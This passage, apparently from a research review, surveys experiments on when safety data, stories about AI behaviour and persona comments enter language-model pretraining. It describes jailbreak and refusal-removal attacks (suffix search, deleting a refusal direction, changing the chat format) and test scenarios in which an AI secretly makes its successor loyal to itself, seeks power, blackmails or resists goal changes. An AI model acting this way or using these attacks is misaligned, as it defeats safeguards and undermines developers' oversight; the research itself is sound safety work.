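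The attack's design limits what this result shows. The researchers searched for a string that makes the model begin its reply with "Sure", and they do not describe trying to lower the tag's probability as well. An attacker who knew about SafeBeam could search for a string that does both.

Sam and colleagues also trained linear probes on 500 safe and 500 unsafe web documents. The earlier the safety material entered pretraining, the better the probes separated the two kinds of text. The effect was slight without tags and much clearer with them. Tag prediction may explain part of it. A model trained with tags should give them a higher probability in harmful text, and a probe on the final layer could detect this because that layer feeds directly into next-token prediction. But probes on the first and middle layers showed a similar trend, so tag prediction is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

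Starting early did little to reduce helpfulness. With ordinary sampling, models that started at 0% or 20% of pretraining were slightly more willing to answer harmless requests. With SafeBeam, earlier starts led to slightly more refusals, but the answers the models gave were more helpful.

### An earlier start also means more safety data

Once the safety material is added, it stays in the mixture until the end of training. If its share of the mixture is constant, a model that gets it from 20% of the way through training receives 80% as much as a model that gets it from the start, and a model that gets it from 60% receives 40% as much. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for this. The table shows how long each model trained with the material and how it scored on tests of ability.

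| Start | Tokens after the material arrives | Average of seven tests | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 billion | 37.2% | 12.7% |
| 20% | 480 billion | 36.7% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 240 billion | 35.6% | 5.8% |
| Never | 0 | 36.1% | 6.0% |

The 0% model answered about twice as many trivia questions as the safe-only model. The rewritten pages may have contained facts that the safe-only corpus lacked, or models may learn more from clean synthetic text. Either way, the models differ in both what they learned and when they learned it.

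Still, safety did not simply rise with the amount of safety data. With ordinary sampling, the 20% model was safer than the 0% model even though it was trained on less of this data. A moderate amount could still be best, as it was in Li and colleagues' 4chan experiment. A model trained on four fifths as much safety data as the 0% model, spread evenly from the first token, might do just as well as the 20% model.

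This pattern also appears only in the results that favour a delay. For SafeBeam and the linear probes, the model with the most safety data did best, so the amount of safety data could explain the whole advantage of the 0% start.

The result could also be due to chance, since the error bars on the attack rates seem to reflect repeated sampling from the same model rather than repeated pretraining. Repeats are expensive because one pretraining run occupied 32 high-end processors for six to seven days. But it would help a great deal to do a single extra run that trains a model from the beginning on a mixture with a lower proportion of safety material, keeping the total amount the same as for the 60% model.

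### The same text placed first or last

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) changed the order of the training text but not its content. They started from a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, saved after 49 billion tokens. They continued pretraining on 500 million tokens of safety text and 500 million tokens of filtered web text, varying which came first. The safety text contains harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those drafts, so it is harmful text with a judgement attached.

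All models then received the same supervised fine-tuning, which included some refusals, and the same DPO training on general preferences. DPO made the models refuse fewer harmful requests, although it was not aimed at safety. The table shows how many percentage points each model's refusal rate fell on three sets of harmful requests.

| Order of the two texts | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
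| Web text, then safety text | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 |
| Safety text, then web text | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 |

The models that saw the safety text last lost much less than those that saw it first, which did about as badly as models with no safety text. Because both orders used the same total amount of safety text, this is cleaner evidence that timing matters than any of the comparisons between start times. The benefit can also disappear quickly, since 500 million tokens of ordinary web text were enough to remove it.

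In their main experiment, Lu and colleagues compared models trained on only one kind of text for the final 500 million tokens. Before DPO, the model with safety text refused no more harmful requests than the model with web text. During DPO, its refusal rate fell by 24.0 points on average, while the web-text model's fell by 32.2. Tests right after supervised fine-tuning would have missed this difference. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task gave a similar result, with drops of 6.1 points for the safety-text model and 16.9 for the web-text model. A second family of models, Pythia, also showed the effect, though its models were less evenly matched at the start.

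The protection that survived DPO was a general tendency to refuse, which is less precise control than these figures suggest. The model with safety text also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the models' output was.

The benefit also shrank as the safety text became a smaller part of training. It was 9.1 points when the 500 million tokens of safety text followed 49 billion other tokens, 3.0 points after 504 billion and 0.5 points after 4 trillion. The 3.0-point result varied so much between runs that the true effect could be zero. If the benefit depends on the safety text's share of training, a developer who wanted safety text equal to 1% of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens would need 59 billion tokens, more than half the size of that model's midtraining data. A tenth of that amount might still help, because Lu and colleagues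 still found a clear effect when they trained the 49-billion-token checkpoint on only 50 million tokens of safety text.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran a matched comparison on a larger scale, training 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. They had a language model write first-person comments on web documents, averaging 53 tokens per comment and based on a written set of values. About a tenth of all documents received a comment, including every document that scored 3 or more on the harm scale of Maini and colleagues and a similar quantity of harmless text.

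One model trained on the harmful documents with comments throughout pretraining. A second model first trained on the same documents without comments, and the comments were added only in midtraining. The documents appeared again at that stage, but the loss covered only the comments. Both models therefore trained on exactly the same tokens, and only the timing of the comments differed.

All the models trained with comments resisted jailbreaks better than an ordinary model and one trained on filtered data. On eight sets of attacks, the model that saw the comments only in midtraining was more robust than the one that saw them throughout. Introducing the comments early gave better results on tests of the model's values. So a developer who mainly wants protection against jailbreaks may not need to label harmful text from the start. Early training on unlabelled harmful text does not necessarily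 prevent labels from working later.

The midtraining comments were also more concentrated and arrived while the learning rate was falling, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of recency. Still, its result agrees with the ordering experiment of Lu and colleagues and with *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), where text about AI behaviour changed base models most when it came late.

### Mixing later training data into pretraining

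Studies using music, chemistry and instruction data seem to support the opposite conclusion. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model keeps a skill better if pretraining includes some of the data for it. They pretrained their main models, which had 135 million parameters, on about 10 billion tokens of web text. They then trained the models on a specialised dataset, such as written music, and finally fine-tuned them on something else, such as chemistry.

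Some models had also seen part or all of the music data in pretraining. All the models then trained on music until they stopped improving, and this early exposure made almost no difference to how well they predicted it. After fine-tuning on chemistry, though, models with more early exposure had forgotten less. Models with 1 billion parameters showed a similar pattern.

Early exposure gave these models extra training on music, so Feng and colleagues ran a second test in which every model saw each piece of music exactly once, either in pretraining or afterwards. Saving all the music for the later stage gave the best result immediately, but moving some of it into pretraining gave the best result after fine-tuning on chemistry. They conclude that splitting the music between the two stages is best for retention.

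They explain this with a simplified network in which each feature's strength is the product of two weights, $w_1 w_2$. Take a feature that only the specialised data uses, and suppose that data calls for a strength of $\beta$. If the specialised data makes up a share $\alpha$ of pretraining, the part of the squared-error loss that depends on this feature is proportional to $\alpha(w_1 w_2 - \beta)^2$. Leaving out constants, gradient descent then changes the first weight at the rate

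$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = \alpha\,(\beta - w_1 w_2)\,w_2.$$

The second weight follows the same rule with the weights swapped. While both are close to zero, each grows in proportion to the other, at a rate of about $\alpha\beta$. Halving the share of specialised data therefore roughly doubles the time the feature takes to appear, and without any specialised data the feature does not grow.

Post-training then does little to strengthen the specialised feature at first, because weights near zero change very slowly. To fit the new data, the network instead changes features that other tasks also use, and later fine-tuning on those tasks overwrites the changes. A network that already has the specialised feature can store more of the skill in it, and later fine-tuning doesn't change the feature if the data never activates it.

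Something similar could protect safety training. Mathematics problems rarely contain harmful requests, so fine-tuning on them might leave a feature specific to such requests intact. This would help explain why models that saw safety material in pretraining stayed safer after such fine-tuning. But language models are not linear networks, and Feng and colleagues measured prediction loss, not refusals.

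Their theory also gives little guidance on when in pretraining to add specialised data. They use "early" to mean before post-training, and they mixed the specialised data throughout pretraining. A model that starts on safety data after 60% of 600 billion tokens still has 240 billion tokens to form a specialised feature. The theory therefore does not conflict with the finding that safety text works best near the end of pretraining.

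Baek, Monti and colleagues (*The Finetuner's Fallacy*, 2026) come closer to comparing different points at which data enters training. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, mixing in a collection of about 300 million tokens of symbolic music, chemistry or mathematical proofs. The collection made up between 0.1% and 5% of the mixture, and at 5% the model saw it about 33 times. They then fine-tuned each model on the same collection.

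Mixing the collection into pretraining lowered the final loss by 0.8% for chemistry, 1.5% for proofs and 2.0% for music. These improvements are small, but ordinary pretraining needs many more tokens to match them. For music, a model with the mixture reached the ordinary model's best result with 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens. Adding general web text during fine-tuning did not close the gap. The models with the mixture saw the collection many more times, but extra passes during fine-tuning would not have helped the ordinary models, which began to overfit after about five.

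The best time to start adding music depended on the size of the collection. With 300 million tokens of music, it was better to mix the music in from the beginning. With 30 million tokens, long pretraining runs repeated the music too often, and it was better to add it only in the last 20 billion tokens, at 1% of the mixture. This late version used 200 million tokens of music, counting repeats, the same as mixing in 0.1% from the start, but it did better than any version that included music from the start.

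This suggests that a developer with labelled harmful text can add a large, varied collection early, but may do better to save a small set of carefully written safety examples for midtraining. Baek and colleagues also found that early mixing helped most when the ordinary corpus contained little similar text. In a translation experiment, the gain rose from about 2% to 5% as the share of Japanese in the ordinary corpus fell from 10% to 0.1%. Toxic text is common on the web but good written judgements about it are rare, so the judgements may benefit more from early placement than the toxic text does. However, both studies measured how well models learn and keep a skill, whereas a developer wants a model to recognise abuse without getting better at producing it.

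### When early data makes later learning harder

A long phase of safe-only text might also make it harder for a model to learn about harmful text afterwards, because neural networks can lose plasticity, becoming harder to change as training goes on. If this happens, the start of training may be a critical learning period, when data has an unusually lasting effect.

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, call the resulting problem primacy bias. They first studied it in small image classifiers. Some networks trained on randomly labelled images before moving to a task with mostly correct labels, while others trained on the mostly correct labels from the start. Small networks that began with random labels never caught up, even when the second phase had four times as many updates as the first. The early training still held them back after they had lost most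 of what they had learned from the random labels.

The gap nearly vanished in the widest networks. Small networks reused many of the same internal units for both tasks, while large ones relied more on different units. Harwani and Zheng suggest that a large network can use its spare capacity to work around what it learned early.

Harwani and Zheng then trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. In the first half of training, a model saw either English or another kind of text, such as code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, every model saw a mix of 75% English and 25% the other kind of text. At all three sizes, the models that began with the other kind were worse at predicting English by the end. Greater size did not prevent this, but the larger models were also given more data, so they had little capacity to spare.

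This comparison has the same flaw as the comparison between start times. English made up 87.5% of all training for the English-first models and 37.5% for the others. The researchers report that each phase was long enough for the models to largely converge, but the 1-billion-parameter model trained on only about 1.4 billion bytes of text. A modern model of that size usually trains on hundreds or thousands of times as much. The image experiments are better evidence for a lasting effect of order, though training on random labels is much more artificial than training on safe web pages.

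Harwani and Zheng also tested a remedy they call Exposure Therapy. Throughout training, they replaced 30% of the updates with updates on examples from a fixed tenth of the English data. By the end of training, the model predicted English better, and its average performance over both kinds of text also improved. The change also raised the share of English in training from 37.5% to about 56%, so some of the benefit probably comes from training on more English.

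Applying the remedy to labelled harmful text would mean including a small, steady amount from the first token and a larger amount later. None of Sam and colleagues' four schedules did this. Such a schedule might combine the good tag predictions of an early start with the safer ordinary output of a later one.

### Why early and late placement could both help

Sam and colleagues suggest that safety training may last longer if the model first trains on general text. The model would then attach judgements about harm to stable representations of ordinary subjects, instead of learning both at once. Glarou and Jaggi found that active suppression of medical knowledge worked best when it started 60% of the way through training, and they explained this in a similar way.

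It is less clear why labelled harmful text would need to be held back for the first 20% of pretraining. In this experiment that is 120 billion tokens, and Merullo and colleagues found good linear representations of common facts after 41 billion. If stable representations are all that matters, starting at 5% or 10% might work just as well, but Sam and colleagues tested no starting points between 0% and 20%.

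The evidence for a recency effect is stronger for refusals. Minder and colleagues propose that recent exposure to judgements strengthens the refusals a model learns in post-training, and Lu and colleagues' ordering experiment fits this well. But recency cannot easily explain the differences between the 0%, 20% and 60% starts, because all three models, unlike the safe-only model, trained on the safety material until the end.

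Starting early may help SafeBeam simply because the model sees more tagged harmful passages, so it should learn to predict more accurately where the tags belong. If so, the amount of labelled text matters rather than its position, and a developer could start later and use more tags with little loss. Prabhumoye and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer toxicity labels for the same control, so any advantage of starting early may also shrink with model size.

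More than one of these mechanisms could be at work, because recognising harm and refusing to help with it are different abilities. Repeated labels could improve recognition, while recent examples could strengthen refusals. A developer who wants both could label harmful text throughout pretraining and repeat some of it in midtraining. Minder and colleagues trained a model this way, and it resisted jailbreaks better than the one that saw comments throughout pretraining but got no second round. However, the model with the second round saw every comment twice, so that round may have helped through repetition as well as recency.

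## Experiments on when text about AI behaviour and values enters pretraining

Post-training teaches a model to speak as an AI assistant, and the model may then imitate the AI systems described in its pretraining data, including ones that lie to people or resist being switched off. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against the developers' intentions. To reduce the risk, developers could delete text about AI, add examples of better AI behaviour or attach judgements to harmful text, and they would have to decide when in training to do so.

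### Stories about AI that behaves well or badly

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, varying only the text about AI. One model trained on the ordinary data, and another trained on the data left after a keyword filter removed most text about AI. The remaining models trained on the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, here called "stories", about an AI that faces a difficult choice and behaves either well or badly. The stories imitate news reports, research papers, film plots and other forms, and they explain why the AI rejected the other option.

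The filter deleted every document that named an AI company or a fictional machine such as Skynet, used a term such as "large language model", or combined a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous". It flagged 9.3% of the web documents. It therefore removed neutral and favourable accounts of AI from the filtered model's training data, along with the hostile ones.

To test the models, Tice and colleagues had a language model write 4,174 questions from material on AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers two actions, one aligned and one that would help an AI protect itself or gain power. In one example, the model is designing its successor and can either follow its developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to its own goals. The researchers based the stories on 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 stories of each kind per question. They held out the other 1,503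 to see whether the effect generalises.

The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices. Stories added "throughout" made up about 1% of the tokens in pretraining and midtraining. The "final stage" was an extra 1 billion tokens after midtraining, half of them from stories.

| Stories added | When | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
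| None | – | 44.7 | 34.9 | 29.2 |
| None, AI text filtered | – | 30.9 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Misaligned | Throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 | 19.0 |
| Misaligned | Midtraining only | 67.2 | 44.6 | 37.9 |
| Misaligned | Final stage only | 73.5 | 45.7 | 39.0 |
| Aligned | Throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| Aligned | Midtraining only | 6.0 | 24.2 | 21.6 |
| Aligned | Final stage only | 0.9 | 15.2 | 12.6 |

Filtering lowered the base model's rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, which suggests that ordinary text about AI does some harm. But after identical post-training, the filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered model shrank to four percentage points. Adding aligned stories throughout training lowered the base model's rate much more than filtering did, to 9%, and to 6% on the held-out questions. Combining the stories with filtering lowered the base model's rate further, to 4%, but gave no consistent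 benefit after post-training.

Scores near 50% are hard to interpret because every question appears with its options in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would score exactly 50%. The ordinary model had the strongest tendency to favour one position, which may account for part of its 45% score. Some of the gap between the ordinary and filtered models could therefore reflect how well they handle the format. But position bias can't explain the extreme scores, such as 73.5% after late misaligned stories or 0.9% after late aligned ones.

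### Misaligned stories that left a safer model

Before post-training, the model with misaligned stories throughout looked slightly worse than the ordinary model (51% against 45%). After post-training, it was clearly better (27% against 35%) and also did better than the filtered model. The order was the same on the held-out questions. When the system prompt identified the models as AI assistants, the gap widened to 27% against 41%.

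Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to target in post-training, the same explanation Li and colleagues gave for their 4chan experiment. Consistent with this, post-training lowered the rate by 24 points in this model and by only 10 in the ordinary one.

But misaligned stories did lasting harm when they were introduced late. The models trained on them only in midtraining or the final stage made misaligned choices about 45% of the time after post-training, ten percentage points more than the ordinary model. These models were no harder to correct, since post-training also lowered their rates by 23 and 28 points, but they started from much higher rates. The model trained on the stories throughout was 16 points better than the midtraining-only model before post-training and 18 points better afterwards, so most of the difference between long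 and late exposure arose before post-training.

This is strange, because the model with stories throughout also trained on the midtraining stories. The two models differ only in the 5 billion tokens of misaligned stories that one of them trained on earlier, yet that model was less misaligned. Recency can't explain this, since both models trained on the same stories last. A model already familiar with such stories may learn little from another batch, while one that first trains on them in midtraining, just after the learning rate has gone back up, may change much more.

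Tice and colleagues also tested the models after every 8.4 billion tokens of midtraining. In the first interval, the rate of misaligned choices dropped substantially in the model trained on misaligned stories throughout, although the proportion of those stories in its data stayed the same. Tice and colleagues have no explanation for the drop and found no obvious mistake in the set-up. Midtraining also introduced practice with multiple-choice questions, which might have changed how the model handles the test more than how it would behave outside it. Each result comes from a single pretraining run costing about 35,000 dollars, so repeating the run for this model would be worth the money.

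The experiment also lacks a control with neutral text about AI. Even a story about a misaligned AI describes the aligned option and explains why the AI rejected it, so the model learns what good behaviour would have been. The benefit might come from long exposure to the subject and have little to do with the bad examples.

### What late aligned stories can do

Base models did better when the aligned stories came later. After post-training, stories throughout gave the best result, at 13.2%, but stories in the final stage alone nearly matched it, at 15.2%, with less than a tenth of the story tokens. A developer could therefore add such stories to a finished base model without repeating pretraining. The average score on seven ability tests fell from 49% to 45% with stories throughout and to 47% with stories only in the final stage.

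Midtraining alone did less well, at 24.2%, even though it used as many story tokens as the final stage. In the final stage, stories made up half of the text instead of 1%, so their concentration may matter as much as their timing.

The effect of the aligned stories also lasted better through post-training when the model had seen them throughout. Post-training raised the rate of misaligned choices by 4 points in that model, 14 points in the final-stage model and 18 points in the midtraining-only model. Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern with music, where early exposure reduced later forgetting. Tice and colleagues attribute the rise in misaligned choices to the content of the safety training, which dealt mostly with toxic and dangerous requests and hardly at all with deception or power-seeking by an AI.

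A model can also score low without these stories. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 had none of them, but it had far more pretraining and fuller post-training, and it also made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time.

The effect is also fairly narrow. Tice and colleagues found that fiction with friendly AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, worked much less well than stories written around the test questions. They also fine-tuned the post-trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips. Such training can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment, and aligned stories in pretraining did not protect against it. After harmless training on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, however, the models kept roughly the rates they had after post-training.

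OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tests the same stories on a stronger model. The researchers midtrained a base model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on 340 million tokens of either aligned or misaligned stories. They then trained it to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, aligned stories still gave the best result and misaligned stories the worst, but the differences were smaller.

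They mostly disappeared on more realistic tests. In conversations, models trained on either kind of story did at least as well as a model trained on neither. Models trained on misaligned stories did better on a test of concern for human well-being, while those trained on aligned stories did better on a test that gives the model an incentive to blackmail someone. When the models worked as agents, the averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of story may make alignment failures more salient, which could help the model learn good behaviour from reinforcement learning. That would fit the surprising result for misaligned stories throughout pretraining. It fits less well with the lasting harm that Tice and colleagues found from misaligned stories in midtraining, although their post-training was very different.

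### Comments in the assistant's own voice

The stories describe AI from the outside. Minder and colleagues instead used first-person comments on web documents to try to give the model a consistent persona, meaning the traits, values and style that stay the same across everything one speaker writes. A pretrained model can imitate many personas from its data, and on one theory post-training builds the assistant from pieces of them. The comments are meant to supply one well-defined persona for post-training to use.

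The comments are based on a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, autonomy and harm. Each comment appears part-way through a document, after a special token that marks the assistant's voice, and responds only to the text before it. The model cannot use the comment when predicting the rest of the document, so it still learns to continue harmful text as its author wrote it. The models given early and late comments trained on the same tokens, so this experiment is a better-matched test of timing than the one with stories.

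Minder and colleagues wrote 678 questions to measure how well the models follow the constitution. Each question offers four plausible actions, only one of which fits the relevant article. In the 3-billion-parameter models, early comments raised the score from 55.2% to 66.7%, while comments in midtraining alone made little difference. A second test used published moral dilemmas in which at least one of two actions is risky, for example because it involves deception. The models with early comments chose the risky action less often than the ordinary, filtered and midtraining-only models.

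Early comments outperformed late ones on these dilemmas by about 4 percentage points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 19 in the 3-billion-parameter one. On the hardest third of the constitution questions, the advantage grew from about 7 points to 14. Small experiments may therefore miss the benefit of starting early. However, the larger model also trained on five times as many tokens and many more comments, and there was only one run at each size. The smaller models all scored between 62.7% and 67.0% on the dilemmas, so the 4-point advantage at that size is close to no effect.

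The dilemmas are also an imprecise measure. Minder and colleagues rechecked the published labels for risky behaviour, judged only 42.8% to be correct, and used only those. The models ranked in the same order with the original labels.

In an exception that is important for controllability, the ordinary model did best on dilemmas about resisting human attempts to change the AI's behaviour or goals. A model with firmer values might be less willing to let its developers revise them. The categories are small, from 61 to 586 questions, so the result could be noise, but a developer who wants a model that is easy to correct should check it before adopting the method.

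The early start gave no such advantage against jailbreaks, where comments in midtraining alone were enough at both sizes.

### Why the comments work, and when they fail

In smaller runs with 1.7-billion-parameter models, Minder and colleagues changed one part of the recipe at a time. Two of the changes bear on whether harmful text is useful. In one run, the model was trained to predict the comments but not the harmful documents around them. Its score for following the constitution fell to about that of the ordinary model, and it resisted jailbreaks only slightly better than that model. In other runs, the comments appeared only on harmful documents or only on harmless ones, and both versions did worse than the full recipe on both measures.

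The recognition explanation can account for both results. A model may need to learn harmful text, not just read it, before it can learn much from a judgement about it. It may also need to see judgements on both kinds of text to tell them apart. But the scores at this size support few firm conclusions. On the constitution questions, the full recipe scored 37% and the ordinary model 26%, where guessing would give 25%. Commenting on only one kind of document probably also halved the number of comments, which alone might have weakened the effect.

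Wording also mattered. Comments in the third person, or plain summaries of the document, left the model close to the ordinary one on the constitution questions. Adding sentences to harmful documents is therefore not enough by itself, and the first-person voice seems to account for part of the effect.

Post-training has to continue in the same voice as the comments. The models learned from replies in which the assistant reflects in the first person and cites the constitution, much as the comments do. Minder and colleagues call the resulting link between the assistant and the pretrained persona "persona binding". To test it, they post-trained on the same prompts with the original replies from public datasets. The average attack success rate of the model with two rounds of comments rose from 12% to 39%, and the early comments lost their advantage on the moral dilemmas. Li, Tang and colleagues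 likewise found that safety verdicts stopped protecting the model when post-training left them out.

Most of the benefit appeared only after post-training. At the end of pretraining, the model with early comments scored 52.1% on the constitution questions and the ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. After both models had the same post-training, the gap grew to more than 11 points. On the dilemmas, it grew from about 3 points to 18. This is good evidence that pretraining can change how a model responds to later training even when the base models score similarly.

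To try to separate what the model learned in each stage, Minder and colleagues also removed from post-training every example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with early comments still cited the missing article, at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the ordinary model never did. Some of what the comments taught therefore carries over to the assistant, though citing an article carries over much more easily than acting on it.

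Raising the share of safety data in post-training from 0% to 60% improved resistance to jailbreaks, mostly between 0% and 5%, but hardly changed the scores on the constitution and the dilemmas. Adding the comments early still gave the best results on both at every setting.

### Losing refusals, and the alignment paradox

Minder and colleagues also attacked the finished models by deleting a direction from their activations. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts through each model and took the difference between the average activations, scaled to length 1. Let $v$ be this refusal direction and $h$ the activations at some point in the model. The attack edits the model's parameters so that $h$ becomes, in effect,

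$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v,$$

which leaves nothing along $v$. All the models then lost most of their resistance to jailbreaks, and those with comments lost the most. Replacing the usual chat format with a plain transcript of questions and answers also broke the refusals, without any change to the parameters.

The models' values were harder to remove. After either change, models with early comments still scored higher on the constitution questions and the dilemmas, and scores on general ability moved by at most three points. Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples gave a similar result. Plain harmful requests succeeded 20% to 60% of the time, up from about 2%, and early comments gave no clear protection, but the models with early comments kept their lead on values. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the success rate back to about 2% for every model.

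To explain why the models with comments lost the most, Minder and colleagues point to *The AI Alignment Paradox* (West and Aydin, 2024), in which two of them argued that better alignment may make a model easier to misalign. A model that behaves well must distinguish good from bad, and training sharpens that distinction. Once the model represents it as a direction cleanly separated from its other knowledge, an attacker can push the model's activations the opposite way and reverse its behaviour without damaging its other abilities. The recognition explanation implies the same risk, because the clear representation that helps a developer steer the model away from harm would also help an attacker steer it towards harm.

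West and Aydin extend the argument to attackers who cannot access the model's internals. Such an attacker might exploit the same distinction with a prompt. They could also have a well-aligned model turn many harmful texts into acceptable ones, then train a second model on the pairs to turn acceptable texts into harmful ones. West and Aydin only sketch these attacks, and do not measure whether better-aligned models are easier to reverse.

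The deletion experiment only weakly supports the paradox. A model that starts with a low attack success rate has more room to get worse, so the models with comments could lose the most even if their refusals were no more fragile than those of other models. If the paradox held, the attack would take less effort on these models or leave them more harmful than the ordinary model. The toxicity experiments of Coalson and colleagues support the paradox more clearly, because reversing the direction made their penalised model far more toxic than the ordinary model under the same range of shifts.

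### Why the two studies seem to disagree about timing

Tice and colleagues recommend adding stories late as an efficient option, while Minder and colleagues argue that values should be present from the start. Part of this disagreement comes from comparing different stages. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the rate after post-training was 24.2% with aligned stories in midtraining alone and 13.2% with stories throughout, so starting early helped there too. Only the concentrated final stage came close to stories throughout, and Minder and colleagues did not test anything similar.

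The tests differ in a way that favours late stories. The stories depict the situation in each test question about 2,800 times, and a model can plausibly learn such specific material shortly before it is tested. The held-out questions are harder, but they share the format and many of the same themes. The comments never dealt with the moral dilemmas that Minder and colleagues used, so doing well on those dilemmas took more generalisation.

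The model trained on stories throughout had eleven times as many story tokens as the models given stories late, so quantity rather than timing could explain its advantage. Minder and colleagues kept the number of comment tokens equal, so their result is better evidence that timing matters, although their late comments were also more concentrated.

If anything, model size makes the disagreement harder to explain. If starting early helps larger models more, the benefit should have been larger in the 6.9-billion-parameter models than in the 3-billion-parameter ones. Post-training more likely explains the difference, since it continued in the voice of the comments in one study and contained little about AI behaviour in the other.

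A developer who can change only the last part of training can therefore expect better resistance to jailbreaks and better answers in situations the added text covers. The reason to start earlier is that the model's values may then carry over to new situations, but the only evidence so far is one study, with a single run at the model size where the effect appears.

### Explaining the rules in midtraining

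Model-spec midtraining, which Li, Wichers and colleagues introduced in 2026, trains a model on documents that link the behaviour a developer wants to the values behind it. The model is then briefly fine-tuned on examples of that behaviour. Several values could explain these examples, and the documents are meant to help the model learn the intended one.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated some of this work. In one experiment, the documents link a liking for cream cheese either to affordability or to support for America, and fine-tuning then teaches the model to favour cream cheese. Let $T$ be how strongly the finished model expresses the broader value. If the documents change what the model learns from fine-tuning, the following sum should be positive:

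$$T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{fine-tuning only}} - T_{\text{documents only}} + T_{\text{neither}}.$$

It was clearly positive in 6 of the 12 combinations of six models and two values, and marginally positive in one more. In several of the others, the documents shifted the model's values with or without the cheese examples.

The documents gave some protection against contrary examples. Baines and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5 on the documents and good examples, after which it showed misaligned behaviour in 6% of agent tests. When 2% of the examples showed the opposite behaviour, the rate rose to 31%, compared with 65% for a model without the documents. When 20% of the examples did so, the rate reached 67%, about the same as before any alignment training.

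They found even less resistance in a setting of their own, where a model assigns crews to trading ships. They midtrained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about a charter for choosing crews fairly. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the right crew under the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter and price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheaper crew cut this to 13%. The model still explained and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked it about its values would not have noticed the change.

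These experiments added the documents to finished base models, so they cannot show whether a charter would hold up better if it had been in the data from the start of pretraining. Minder and colleagues' chemistry test suggests that it might, but training on chemistry only dilutes what a model has learned about values, whereas the 164 examples contradicted it. Nobody seems to have trained a model on contradictory examples after it learned its values early in pretraining.

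## Evidence from released models and developers' practice

Released models provide weaker causal evidence than controlled training runs because they have no matched comparison group. A released model can show that ordinary data is enough for some kind of control, but not how much easier control would have been if the data had contained more harmful text, or less.

### Trait directions in Olmo 3

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for persona vectors in 17 pretraining checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. They studied the traits of evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), impoliteness and humour.

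Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers had each checkpoint continue a text about a character called Alex. For the evil vector, some prompts described Alex as malicious and others as kind, and all put him in an everyday situation, such as finding a neighbour's lost wallet. A language model judged the continuations, and the researchers kept only coherent ones that showed the intended trait. The persona vector is the average activation over the malicious continuations minus the average over the kind ones. When steering, they scaled the added vector in proportion to the typical length of the model's activations, so its relative strength was the same at every checkpoint.

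Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. They may form earlier, since the method only works once a model can write coherently. Vectors from early checkpoints also steered the fully post-trained model. The humour vector, however, had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

This bears on whether developers need to add harmful data. If 2% of Olmo 3's first 13 billion training tokens were toxic, the model had trained on about 260 million toxic tokens by that point, roughly an eighth as many as Li and colleagues' 10% model. An ordinary curated corpus therefore seems to be enough to produce a working steering direction. However, Li and colleagues could also steer their clean model. They claim that extra toxic text makes steering more effective, and a study of one model cannot test that claim.

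The vectors also give only modest control. With the best extraction method, steering the final pretraining checkpoint towards evil raised its average evil score from 1.6 to 14.4 out of 100. Vectors from character descriptions, dialogues and stories all worked, but their cosine similarities with one another were below 0.5, so there is no single "evil" direction. The main tests steered models towards the traits, whereas developers usually want to steer away from them.

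Moskvoretskii and colleagues' results don't establish their claim that developers should intervene on these traits during pretraining, especially at its start. A model that can form such a direction in 13 billion tokens might also be able to form or reshape one later. The earliest vectors had a similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, so they changed a lot after they first appeared.

In Apertus-8B, the second model studied, evil vectors taken before the model had seen 13 trillion of its 15 trillion pretraining tokens had almost no effect on the finished model, although early vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly still worked. The two models differ in data, tokenizer and training recipe, so nobody can tell which difference is responsible for the different results.

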